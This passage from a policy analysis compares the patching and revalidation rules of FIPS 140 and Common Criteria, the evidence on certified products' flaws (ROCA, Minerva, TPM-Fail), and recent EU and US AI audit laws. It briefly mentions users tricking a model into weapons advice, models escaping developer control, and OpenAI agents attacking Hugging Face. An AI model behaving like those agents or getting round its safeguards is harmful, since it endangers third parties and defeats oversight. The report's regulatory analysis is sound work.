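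NIST's $2,500 fee for revalidating a CVE fix is small beside the cost of a full submission, but it adds up for a vendor that patches often. A vendor that revalidated one fix every month would pay $30,000 a year, nearly twice the fee for validating a new Level 1 module. Combining several CVEs in one submission can save money, but the earliest fixes then stay unvalidated for longer.

The vendor also has a financial reason to file an update rather than a CVE submission. An update gives the certificate another five years, even if the module hasn't changed, while a CVE submission leaves the expiry date unchanged. A vendor whose certificate is close to expiring might therefore delay a fix and include it in the next update, to avoid paying for two reviews.

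A vendor that wants a different laboratory to do the work must give it the source code and design documents for both the validated module and the changed one. For most code changes, the vendor must also provide the original test report. The new laboratory has to confirm that it is starting from exactly the module the CMVP validated. This precaution is sensible, but it favors the first laboratory, which already has the material and may therefore be able to charge more.

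The CVE route is also closed to modules still waiting for validation, because NIST accepts revalidations only for modules that have completed it. If someone publishes a flaw while a module is in the queue, the vendor has to use the more limited rules for changing a pending submission. This was likely to happen to many modules under the backlog, when waits of a year or more were common.

An agency that uses an open-source module may be able to apply a published fix itself, but any modification by a user ends the module's validation. Users may recompile unmodified code if the module's security policy explains how, and they may move a Level 1 module to a compatible operating system on their own responsibility. Neither exception covers a security patch, because a patch changes the code.

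### Do vendors hold fixes back?

These rules give vendors reasons to delay a fix, or to fix the product without updating its certificate. Finding out which they do would require knowing when each flaw became public, when the vendor shipped a patch, and when the scheme approved it. The available evidence mostly covers approval dates.

The best-known figure comes from Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a blog post on hardware security modules, which hold encryption keys so that applications and administrators cannot copy them. The post reports that 324 of 415 recently validated FIPS 140-3 modules, or 78 percent, had no recorded public update since their first validation.

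The author does not want buyers to give up such devices. He cites Storm-0558, a group of attackers who obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to break into customers' email. The key had leaked from an isolated system into an ordinary engineering environment. A device that never releases its keys makes that kind of theft much harder. But he objects that buyers also get old, closed code. He argues that the cryptography seldom fails, but that the code around it, which reads commands and checks firmware files, is often written in C, where a malformed input can let an attacker take control. Tools for finding such errors improve every year while the validated code stays the same.

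#### How young certificates affect the count

Nearly all of the 415 certificates behind the 78 percent were recent. According to Corsec, only 19 FIPS 140-3 modules had completed validation by May 2024, so at least 396 of the 415 were certified later. Many had hardly had time to need an update.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that all the certificates are the same age and that vendors update them at random, at a constant average rate. Then:

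share with no update = e^(−updates per year × age in years)

The observed share is 0.78, so the rate multiplied by the age is about 0.25. That share could reflect a high rate if the certificates were new or a low rate if they were old.

| Age of the certificates | Average time between updates | Modules that would never be updated in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 years | 8% |
| 1 year | 4 years | 29% |
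| 2 years | 8 years | 54% |

Real certificates differ in age, so these are only rough guides. Almost all of them dated from after May 2024, so their average age in the 2026 count was probably below two years, which makes the bottom row too pessimistic. Even the top row describes slow maintenance for software that attackers study constantly, but it is much better than a market in which four out of five vendors abandon their modules once they have the certificate.

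#### What the public record misses

The CMVP's way of recording changes also makes the count less accurate. A CVE fix alters the existing certificate, but an update produces a new certificate with a new number. Depending on how the author treated these, a module that had received a substantial security fix could appear in the data as two modules, neither with a recorded update. Conversely, some of the 91 modules with a recorded update may never have been patched, since a new telephone number or operating system also counts as a change to the certificate.

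More important, a vendor can ship a patch and never apply to have it validated, so the certificate stays the same although the product has changed. Unmitigated Risk acknowledges this possibility but says it is more likely that vendors have not patched. It offers no evidence for that, and an outsider would struggle to find any when the firmware is closed. The count also doesn't separate modules that had a published flaw from modules that had none. A module with no known flaw doesn't need a security fix, so leaving it alone may have been the right decision.

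Some of the code that worries the author may not be subject to these rules. He describes vendors who copy U-Boot, an open-source program that starts up embedded devices, and then leave their copy untouched for years. He also says that such programs often sit outside the cryptographic boundary. When they do, the vendor can fix them without submitting anything to the CMVP, so FIPS 140 is not the reason it hasn't. If the boundary covers the whole device, the fix has to go through a laboratory. A vendor that draws a narrow boundary can therefore patch more of its product freely, but the laboratory will have examined less of it.

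Even the smallest code change requires a laboratory and a fee, so leaving a bug alone is the cheapest choice for a vendor whose customers do not ask about it. Peter Hesse, a reader who commented on the post, is right about this when he writes that vendors leave old code in place because "the rules punish them for fixing it". He overstates the rules when he says that any change means a new validation, with high costs and a wait of a year or more, because only the largest changes require a full submission.

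Hesse would like NIST to rerun its automated algorithm tests after every bug fix and to publish how out of date each certificate is. The tests would be quick, but they would cover only the algorithms, and his main worry in the post is the code around them. He also complains that the public list makes a module untouched since 2019 look the same as one patched eleven times. Each certificate's page has a validation history, so this complaint applies only to patches that never went through revalidation, and nobody can count those.

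#### Twenty-five maintenance updates

Janovsky and colleagues looked at what vendors do under Common Criteria. They searched for certified products in which a vulnerability became known after certification and before the scheme published a maintenance update. They found 25 such updates and read them to learn why each vendor had made one. All 25 contained some analysis of vulnerabilities, and the researchers found three practices troubling.

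In one case the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product, off by default, and changed the manual to tell customers to keep it off. FIPS 140 similarly lets an old version stay on the certificate if its security policy deals with the flaw. Customers can follow such an instruction on the day the flaw becomes public, because there is no new version to approve. However, it protects only the customers who read it, and Patel warns that administrators may not know that the certified configuration has its own manual.

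Another vendor used a maintenance update to fix three CVEs three years after the product's certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. This is the clearest case for the critics, but it doesn't establish who was at fault. The evaluator should have searched public sources for known flaws, and may have missed these or judged that they did not apply. The date of the update shows when the certificate covered the fixes, but the vendor could have sent customers the patch much earlier and applied for the update only when it had enough changes to justify the work.

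In several other updates, the vendor argued that the flaw was outside the evaluation boundary. That may have been correct, since vendors choose the boundary and often choose a narrow one, but a customer who uses the vulnerable function is exposed either way. The reasoning was in the unpublished impact reports, so neither the researchers nor customers could check it.

The sample is small and includes only vendors that applied for an update, so it can't show how often vendors withhold patches. It leaves out vendors that ignored a flaw, as well as those that patched promptly and let the certificate lapse. The study does establish that a certificate can go years without reflecting a known flaw, and that the public documents do not always explain why.

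#### Two sets of packages

Canonical, which develops the Linux distribution Ubuntu, avoids holding fixes back by offering two sets of packages. One contains the cryptographic modules exactly as validated, for customers who must show an auditor a certificate. The other includes the security fixes made since then, for customers who care more about known flaws.

This is evidence against a general claim that certification stops vendors from patching. Canonical releases the fix and leaves the customer to decide which set to install. Canonical also has to maintain both sets, an expense that a large software company can spread over many customers. A maker of specialized hardware with a few hundred customers may decide that a second version isn't worth maintaining.

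Overall, the evidence for the charge against vendors is weaker than critics suggest. It shows that many certificates fall behind the products they cover and that the rules reward vendors for letting this happen, but not how often customers went without a patch because of a certificate. The charge that customers are left with a bad choice doesn't depend on how often this happened, because it follows from the rules themselves.

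### NIST's advice to patch

The CMVP is often asked whether installing a security patch ends a module's validation. In its notice, NIST answers that the patched version is not validated, because nobody has tested the changed code, though the original version remains validated. NIST still "strongly" recommends patching. It considers it generally best to address a known risk quickly and have the vendor follow up with an expedited validation.

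NIST leaves the decision to each organization, which is supposed to follow its own procedures for managing vulnerabilities and risk. The CMVP says it has neither the information nor the authority to decide for them. This is partly reasonable, because the program's staff don't know whether an agency's router faces the open internet or sits in a locked room with no outside connection, and waiting is far more dangerous in the first case.

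An agency that wants to follow the advice still has to reconcile it with NIST's manual for the same program, which tells federal agencies that "if cryptography is required, then it must be validated", and that unvalidated cryptography gives data no protection. Taken literally, this would mean that an agency that installs an urgent fix has gone from weak encryption to none. In fact, a module with one flaw repaired is usually safer than it was before, but an auditor checking compliance will go by the manual.

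For systems already in use, agencies have some freedom to follow the advice. A security officer who patches can cite the CMVP's notice to explain why. NIST also lets agencies weigh the risk of continuing to use modules on the Historical List, so they can already choose to run modules without an active certificate. But she still has to take responsibility for the decision, while a colleague who leaves the validated version in place can point to a certificate, at least until the CMVP revokes it.

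New purchases are harder. The notice has no exemption that lets an agency buy the patched version as if it were validated. CNSS allows deferrals for national security systems, but not for encryption products, so an agency covered by its rules has to either wait for the CMVP to approve the fixed module or buy the vulnerable version and patch it afterwards.

Contractors may be in a worse position, because they answer to auditors they do not control. Allison's warning to defense contractors about Historical certificates could apply equally to a patched module with no certificate of its own. NIST's advice is sound, but contractors cannot follow it without risk until the people who write the purchasing and audit rules adopt it.

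## Checking whether certified products are more secure

Long waits and awkward patching rules might be justified if certification made products much safer. This is hard to establish because there is no clean comparison of certified products with similar uncertified ones. The evidence comes from laboratories' records of what they found during testing and from flaws that outsiders discovered later.

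### What a fair comparison would need

An ideal experiment would take a few hundred finished products, put a random half of them through evaluation, and then pay one team to attack them all with equal effort. The difference in the number of flaws found in the two halves would measure how many evaluation had removed. Vendors would be unlikely to agree to this, because chance would decide which of them could sell to the government.

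Comparing certified and uncertified products already on the market is a weak test of whether certification improves security, because vendors decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate. Those that seek one need government customers, staff to write the documents and money for a laboratory. Such companies might build better products even without a scheme. Lipner likewise left open whether vendors would have added the Orange Book's C2 features anyway.

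Counts of published vulnerabilities also distort the comparison, because they include only flaws that someone has found and reported. Suppose a certified router has 10 flaws, and researchers find six of them because governments use the router, which makes it worth attacking. An uncertified router has 20 flaws, but few people examine it and they find only four. The uncertified router would look more secure despite having twice as many flaws.

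Schemes could collect better evidence without a full experiment. They could plant known flaws in a product, send it to several laboratories and record how many each one finds. They could also have a second laboratory re-examine a random sample of certified products. Outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation, because the laboratories keep their steps, tools and results confidential. Janovsky and colleagues recommend designing tests that others can repeat. The cheapest measure would be to record every flaw found during evaluation. GAO found in 2006 that NIAP was not doing this.

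### Flaws found during testing

In 2002 Annabelle Lee, director of NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program, said that 80 of 164 modules submitted for FIPS 140 evaluation had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). Of 332 algorithms, 88 had security flaws.

The 2011 NIST handout *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* reported that 61 percent of modules had security flaws that vendors corrected during testing. A companion handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*, reported a figure of 8 percent for algorithms.

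The share of faulty algorithms fell from 27 percent to 8 percent while the share of faulty modules rose from 49 percent to 61 percent, assuming the laboratories counted the same way both times. One possible reason is that a vendor can compare an algorithm's output with the correct answers before submitting it, but has no comparable set of answers for the design of a whole module.

NIST concluded that without the program the government would have had "less than a 50 percent chance" of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This assumes that vendors would have shipped all the flaws the laboratories found if no one had been checking, but some vendors probably leave mistakes for the laboratory to find. It also assumes that unsubmitted modules are about as good as submitted ones. If companies that avoid testing make worse modules, NIST understated the benefit. NIST did not report how serious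 the flaws were, and its figures came from laboratories that are paid to test.

Even so, these figures are the best evidence in favor of evaluation, because they concern flaws that vendors fixed before the government relied on the product. The only figures for Common Criteria are NIAP's rough estimates.

Common Criteria testing also exposes false claims. In one of Patel's examples, a Security Target states that a device fully checks the digital credentials of any server it connects to, but the device accepts a chain of credentials even when one in the middle has been revoked. Few customers would run such a test themselves.

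### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

Laboratory figures cover the flaws that evaluators caught. To study those that remained, Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and matched them to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's catalogue of CVEs.

Each CVE in the database lists the affected products by vendor, name and version. For each certificate, the researchers' program looked for entries with the same vendor and a matching version number, then compared the product's name with the certificate's title. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 randomly chosen certificates with at least one match and found that 89 percent of the matches were correct. This figure, called precision, does not measure how many true matches the program missed. The researchers accepted more misses to reduce the number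 of false matches.

The program found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, of which 88 were active and 274 archived. This is about 7 percent of the total, but the other 93 percent may also include products with known flaws, because the program could link only 684 certificates to any product name in the database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is biased too, since a product may get an entry in the database because someone has reported a flaw in it.

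Fifty-nine percent of the matched vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. An evaluator could not have found these by searching public sources, although careful testing might have exposed some. The other 41 percent were already public, so evaluators may have missed them. But the program could not detect whether the vendor had patched the certified version, or whether the flaw was in a part of the product outside the evaluation boundary.

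The evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. The researchers still counted flaws in parts outside the evaluation's boundary, because they thought most customers would expect the certificate to cover the whole product.

The study came closest to comparing certified and uncertified software when it looked at types of flaw. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it, were the most common type, followed by failures to check input. Other researchers had found a similar mix in open-source projects. Evaluation therefore did not seem to eliminate any common type of mistake, though certified products could still have had far more or far fewer flaws than the open-source projects.

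Known flaws also seldom seemed to end a certificate early. The researchers found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, and only two of them were for products with a matched CVE.

### Whether a higher level means fewer flaws

The researchers then tested whether products with higher Evaluation Assurance Levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They counted the vulnerabilities published while a product's certificate was valid, and measured severity by the standard base score, which runs from 0 to 10.

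To compare level with severity, the researchers ranked the products by each and measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they have no consistent relationship. They did the same for individual requirements within the levels.

| What the evaluation graded | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
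|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| How much of the product the vendor keeps under version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| The laboratory's search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| How much the vendor's own tests cover | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| The laboratory's independent tests | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| The vendor's procedures for fixing reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

A product's level had almost no relationship with its number of known vulnerabilities and only a modest correlation (−0.28) with their severity. Under the usual statistical assumptions, if one picked two products at different levels, the higher-level one would have the less severe flaws about six times in ten, compared with five by chance.

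This correlation is the best statistical support for deeper examination, and it is unlikely to be a fluke of sampling. The study's p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, is about 1 in 24,000. But the correlation is based on few products. Only products with a known flaw have an average severity, so at most 362 certificates could count, and the p-value implies a sample of about 190. Many of these may be successive versions of one product with the same flaws, which would make the evidence weaker than the p-value suggests.

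The researchers left smartcards out of the correlation because smartcard makers rarely report flaws through the CVE system. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities among certified smartcards, affecting 23 certificates. Smartcards and their chips make up much of the market at EAL4 and above, so the correlation is of little use for judging the most deeply examined products. It also excludes the US scheme's newer certificates, which have no EAL.

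Product type could also produce the correlation. Severity scores are higher for flaws that attackers can exploit over a network than for flaws that require physical access. If makers of isolated devices choose high levels and makers of web-facing products choose low ones, higher levels will correlate with lower scores even if evaluation has no effect. The researchers report that the share of products with known flaws was uniform across the categories they kept, but they did not adjust the severity figures for product type.

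Another explanation is that disciplined vendors may write safer code and also find high levels easier to reach. Good version control correlated as strongly with severity as the laboratory's search for vulnerabilities did, though tracking versions does little by itself to prevent a severe bug. The requirements also tend to rise together from one EAL to the next, so the table does not show the separate effect of each.

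In the last row, products whose vendors had stricter procedures for fixing reported flaws had slightly more known vulnerabilities. The researchers report no positive associations, but they tested only for negative ones. A test in the other direction would have given a p-value of about 0.006 for this association, below their threshold of 0.01. A likely reason is that vendors with a good process for receiving reports publish more of them, so a higher count may not mean a less secure product.

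### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

ROCA, the best-known failure of a certified product, affected smartcards, which the study's statistics leave out. In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that Infineon's smartcard chips generated weak encryption keys and traced the flaw to a software library in use since 2012 at the latest. Devices containing the library had both FIPS 140-2 certificates and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 or higher.

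#### How the keys went wrong

An RSA key pair starts with two secret prime numbers. Multiplying them gives a number that the owner can publish, because nobody knows a practical way to recover two large random primes from their product. Finding such primes takes a smartcard a long time, so Infineon's library constructed them by a formula:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of the first few dozen primes or more, depending on the length of the key, and anyone can work it out. "Mod M" means the remainder after division by M. For a given key length, only k and a vary from one prime to the next. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k and a together have only 99 bits, so the library chose from about 2^99 possible primes when it should have had close to 2^256.

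An attacker guesses a, which gives the prime's remainder, and then uses a method published by Don Coppersmith in 1996 to calculate the rest of the prime. With the full M there are too many values of a to try. The researchers found that a smaller number, the product of some of M's prime factors, still gave enough information and left far fewer values to guess.

A flawed key of 2048 bits, the common length at the time, would take less than 100 years to break on one processor core in the worst case, or about five weeks on a thousand cores. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Svenda, 2025) estimates that a properly random key of that length would take more than six quadrillion processor-years.

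The researchers noticed the pattern without seeing Infineon's code, by generating keys on the cards and studying their statistics. An evaluator with access to the code could have worked out how few primes the formula allowed, although turning that weakness into a practical attack took new mathematics. Nemec and colleagues criticize certification for rewarding secrecy, because a product scores better if its design is hard for attackers to obtain. They argue that this secrecy delayed the discovery and so increased the number of weak devices in use.

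#### Nine months of warnings

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017. On 20 June an Austrian organization affected by the flaw sent an incident notice to all EU member states, and Austria cancelled the electronic credentials on cards issued before 9 June. Estonia's information system authority read the warning but decided it did not concern Estonian cards, according to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*. The authority recognized the problem only when the researchers contacted Estonia in late August.

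Accounts differ on who else had warned Estonia. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, claimed to have told the government in June, but officials said the information was very vague. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, said that neither Gemalto nor Infineon had told the country, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*.

The researchers published a summary of their findings in October. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, the police and border guard saw no reason at that point to suspend the cards' credentials and still planned to begin updates in November. In early November the government shut down 760,000 cards, most of which had not yet been updated.

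As *Painted into a corner* (Gutmann, 2017) points out, Estonian rules for legally binding signatures required the card to generate its own keys. This ruled out the simplest repair, which was to generate good keys on another computer and copy them to the cards. The post calls the affair a "fiasco" for both certification regimes. Estonia was able to update cards over the internet, and their firmware contained other cryptographic libraries. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (Estonian Information System Authority, 2018) credits those libraries with sparing the country a much more severe impact, and estimates that the flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide.

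#### Tracing the chip through its certificates

Certification documents could have helped Estonia recognize the problem in June. Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed the search, starting from the two smartcard products listed in the Austrian notice. The certificates for those products referred to two certificates for Infineon chips, and more than 100 other certificates referred to the same chips. None of these covered the Estonian card, because it used a different chip with the same faulty library. To find that card, an investigator would have had to realize that the affected chips shared the library, then search for every chip that contained it.

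The CVE entry was a poor guide to which products were affected, because it listed mainly laptops with Infineon security chips and omitted the smartcards. It did give the library's version number, and a search for that number on the official Common Criteria website returned 32 certificates. The researchers' program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Some of the 119 may be false alarms, because a certificate can refer to another without its product containing the same component. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, unlike Estonian officials in June 2017.

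The public documents therefore recorded which products shared a component, and few vendors of uncertified products publish anything comparable. But the records were scattered across free-form PDF files from national schemes that used different numbering systems. Customers got no automatic warning when a component turned out to be faulty.

### Minerva and TPM-Fail

Two later discoveries, Minerva and TPM-Fail, concerned chips that leaked secrets through timing. Each time such a chip signs a message, it uses a fresh random number. If shorter numbers take less time to process, an attacker who times enough signatures can work out the private key. The attack in *Minerva*, by Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues, needed 2,100 signatures, an ordinary card reader and about half an hour.

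The attacked card was certified, but its certificates did not cover this attack. FIPS 140-2 did not require laboratories to test for the kind of leak the attack exploited, and the card's Common Criteria evaluation did not include the signing function in its security requirements. The card relied on a separately certified software toolbox, which had a secure signing function and a fast one. The card's maker used the fast one, although the toolbox's Security Target warned that it had no protection against certain leaks and "must not be used for secure data".

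The evaluators of the toolbox had correctly described its limits, but nobody made sure that the company building on it respected them. Still, the researchers could identify the likely cause from the public documents, and the vendor later confirmed it.

The TPM-Fail vulnerability affected a computer security chip with both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates. Its discoverers identified one affected Common Criteria certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues found six with matching firmware versions.

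Schemes can act on such discoveries. After outside researchers found and published EUCLEAK, another leak in Infineon's software, some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had to go through certification again with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Customers then had a certified version without the known flaw.

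## How current AI rules treat audits and model updates

A Common Criteria or FIPS 140 certificate covers one version of a product. The AI laws that US states have passed since 2025 deal mainly with the company that develops a model, and the company can release a new version without anyone's approval. The European Union's rules for AI systems it considers high-risk are closer to the older approach, but they allow many more changes before a system needs a new assessment.

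### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks the system and its documents against the Act's rules on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most uses, including hiring and credit, the provider does this itself. A notified body, which is an outside organization approved by a national authority, must assess some biometric systems and the AI in certain products, such as medical devices. Its certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

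Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore fix a typing error in the interface without a new assessment, whereas the same fix would take a Common Criteria product outside its certificate.

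The article also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider decided on them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. Suppose a hiring system retrains every month on new applications. The provider could specify where the data will come from, what retraining may alter and how far the error rates may move. Updates within those limits need no new assessment. If the provider later adds an analysis of video interviews outside the plan, it must work out whether this affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

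Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act does not require an outside review of an update that fits the plan set at the initial assessment, which makes monthly retraining practical. The EU's Common Criteria scheme treats some patches similarly, but a laboratory still reviews each one. Under the AI Act, a provider that assesses its own system writes the plan, approves it and decides whether each update fits. Article 43(4) suits changes whose effects the provider can predict, such as retraining on the same kind of data. It is much less useful for a general-purpose model, because developers often don't know what further training will enable a model to do until they have tested it.

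### Model reports under the EU Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. Its safety rules apply to the most capable models. A developer that signs the code writes a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and sends it to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none.

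The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks, such as new capabilities from further training or a connection to new tools. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it is about to release a more capable model.

This is a sensible test for an update because it depends on whether the developer's reasons for releasing the model still hold, rather than on a change of version number alone. But the developer applies the test itself, and may not want to conclude that its own reasons no longer hold. The AI Office does not issue a certificate for the model, so buyers have no official list of certified models to check.

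### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes on the bill as 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

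The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The audit applies to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

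The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements for this framework, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the company's risk thresholds are appropriate. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, even if the tests were too easy.

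The company chooses and pays its auditor, as vendors do under Common Criteria. Illinois bars the company and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the company from tying payment to the results. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, which is the kind of pressure Anderson and Fuloria described. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and access to experts in frontier-model safety, but needs no license.

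The company must give the auditor all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require her to read the material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving her report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

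No official has to accept the report before the company can release a model, so a shortage of government reviewers could not create a queue like the CMVP's. But Illinois also has no equivalent of NIAP's validators, so the state will find it hard to tell a careful audit from a superficial one, especially where the company has redacted the details.

Under a separate duty, a company that releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, must publish a transparency report by the day of release. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The company also sets the threshold for a substantial modification, because its framework must describe how it decides when a change is large enough to need a report.

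The auditor can check later whether the company followed its own definition. If the company releases a model just after an audit, that check could be almost a year away. By then the company may have replaced the model.

### Approved auditors in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The state started with the auditors, and neither law requires developers to have their models audited.

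The first law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organizations, which are auditors that the state has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 a state agency must decide how auditors apply for this status, what qualifications they need and when they can lose the status. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organizations to charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. It also provides that the state does not endorse any AI system or model. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

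The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling the kinds of audit the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor can still hope to be hired by the company once the audit ends.

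The original plan for SB 813 was much closer to the older regimes. Private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified individual models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, and the model was certified at the time of the injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

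That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certificates, as the government's purchasing rules did for operating systems and firewalls. It could also have discouraged them from changing a certified model. If a certificate had covered only one version, a developer that shipped an urgent fix would have lost its protection until the certifier approved the new version. Legislators dropped both the certificates and the presumption, which removed most of developers' incentive to volunteer for an audit.

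New York's RAISE Act does not require audits either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws largely harmonized and expects them to work as a national standard, since frontier model developers will operate in all three states. If so, Illinois's law will in practice determine how often the country's largest AI companies must be audited.

### A federal proposal with licensed verifiers

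Congress may replace the Illinois rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill, went to committee in July 2026. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers for audits, risk transparency and incident reports.

The bill has two tiers. A large developer is one that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

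This verifier would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, but the bill offers no method for weighing the two. Verifiers could easily disagree about how many useful medical discoveries would justify a small increase in the risk of an epidemic, for example. The Orange Book's evaluators argued for years over the far simpler question of what counted as a "named object".

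The verifier would decide how often to report based on how the risks were changing, but would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not redact the government's copy. A verifier could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to follow its advice. It could also lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete.

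A verifier that could lose its license has a reason to be strict, which laboratories paid by vendors mostly lack. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, praises it for not writing one testing method into law. That should save time, since nobody would have to amend a statute to replace an outdated test. But two verifiers could use different tests, and a developer could look for the one whose tests its models were likely to pass. Under NIAP's exact conformance, by contrast, every laboratory has to apply the same profile.

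Independent examination is also expensive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running AI models. That is more than the lowest price NIAP's Schaffer quoted in 2004 for a complete EAL4 evaluation, though prices have risen since. METR also used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. OpenAI thus provided both the budget and the main tool for an investigation of its own product, and a ban on payment by results would not affect that kind of dependence.

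### Three changes to one model

The rules differ most in which changes they cover. Suppose a very large developer releases a model in March 2028, with the Illinois law and the EU code in effect and the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced. The developer then makes three changes.

In April the developer finds that users can trick the model into giving advice on weapons, and adjusts a filter to stop them. It can ship the fix the same day. Because the fix makes the model safer, the developer is unlikely to need a new report under any of the three sets of rules. Neither version of the model has a certificate, so customers don't have to choose between a certificate and a fix, as the agency with the vulnerable router did.

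In June the developer lets the model run programs on customers' computers. The FRONTIER Act counts a new feature as a substantial modification if it requires a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, the developer would have to publish a transparency report by the day of release. Under the EU code, new tools can also be a reason to update the Model Report. In Illinois, whether the change triggers a requirement depends on the threshold in the developer's own framework.

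In September the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run it without the developer's filters. The FRONTIER Act lists this as another example of a substantial modification. The Illinois law requires a report for a new or substantially modified model. A company could argue that it owes no new report because the weights have not changed, even though publishing them removes most of its control over how people use the model.

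The federal definition also has a gap. It refers to a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, which does not clearly cover further training that makes the model more capable without changing its features. The developer might treat the result as a new model, which would need a report anyway. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set a more precise threshold, whereas Illinois leaves the threshold to each company.

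The table compares the rules on examination. It leaves out duties to report accidents and other incidents.

| Rule | Subject of the examination | Examiner | How often | Change that triggers a new examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | Before sale, and again when a notified body's certificate expires | A substantial modification, unless the provider planned it in the first assessment |
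| EU Code of Practice | A highly capable general-purpose model | The developer, normally with independent evaluators | For release, then at least every six months for its most capable models | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company's compliance | An auditor the company chooses | Yearly from 2028 | None; a substantially modified model needs only the company's own report |
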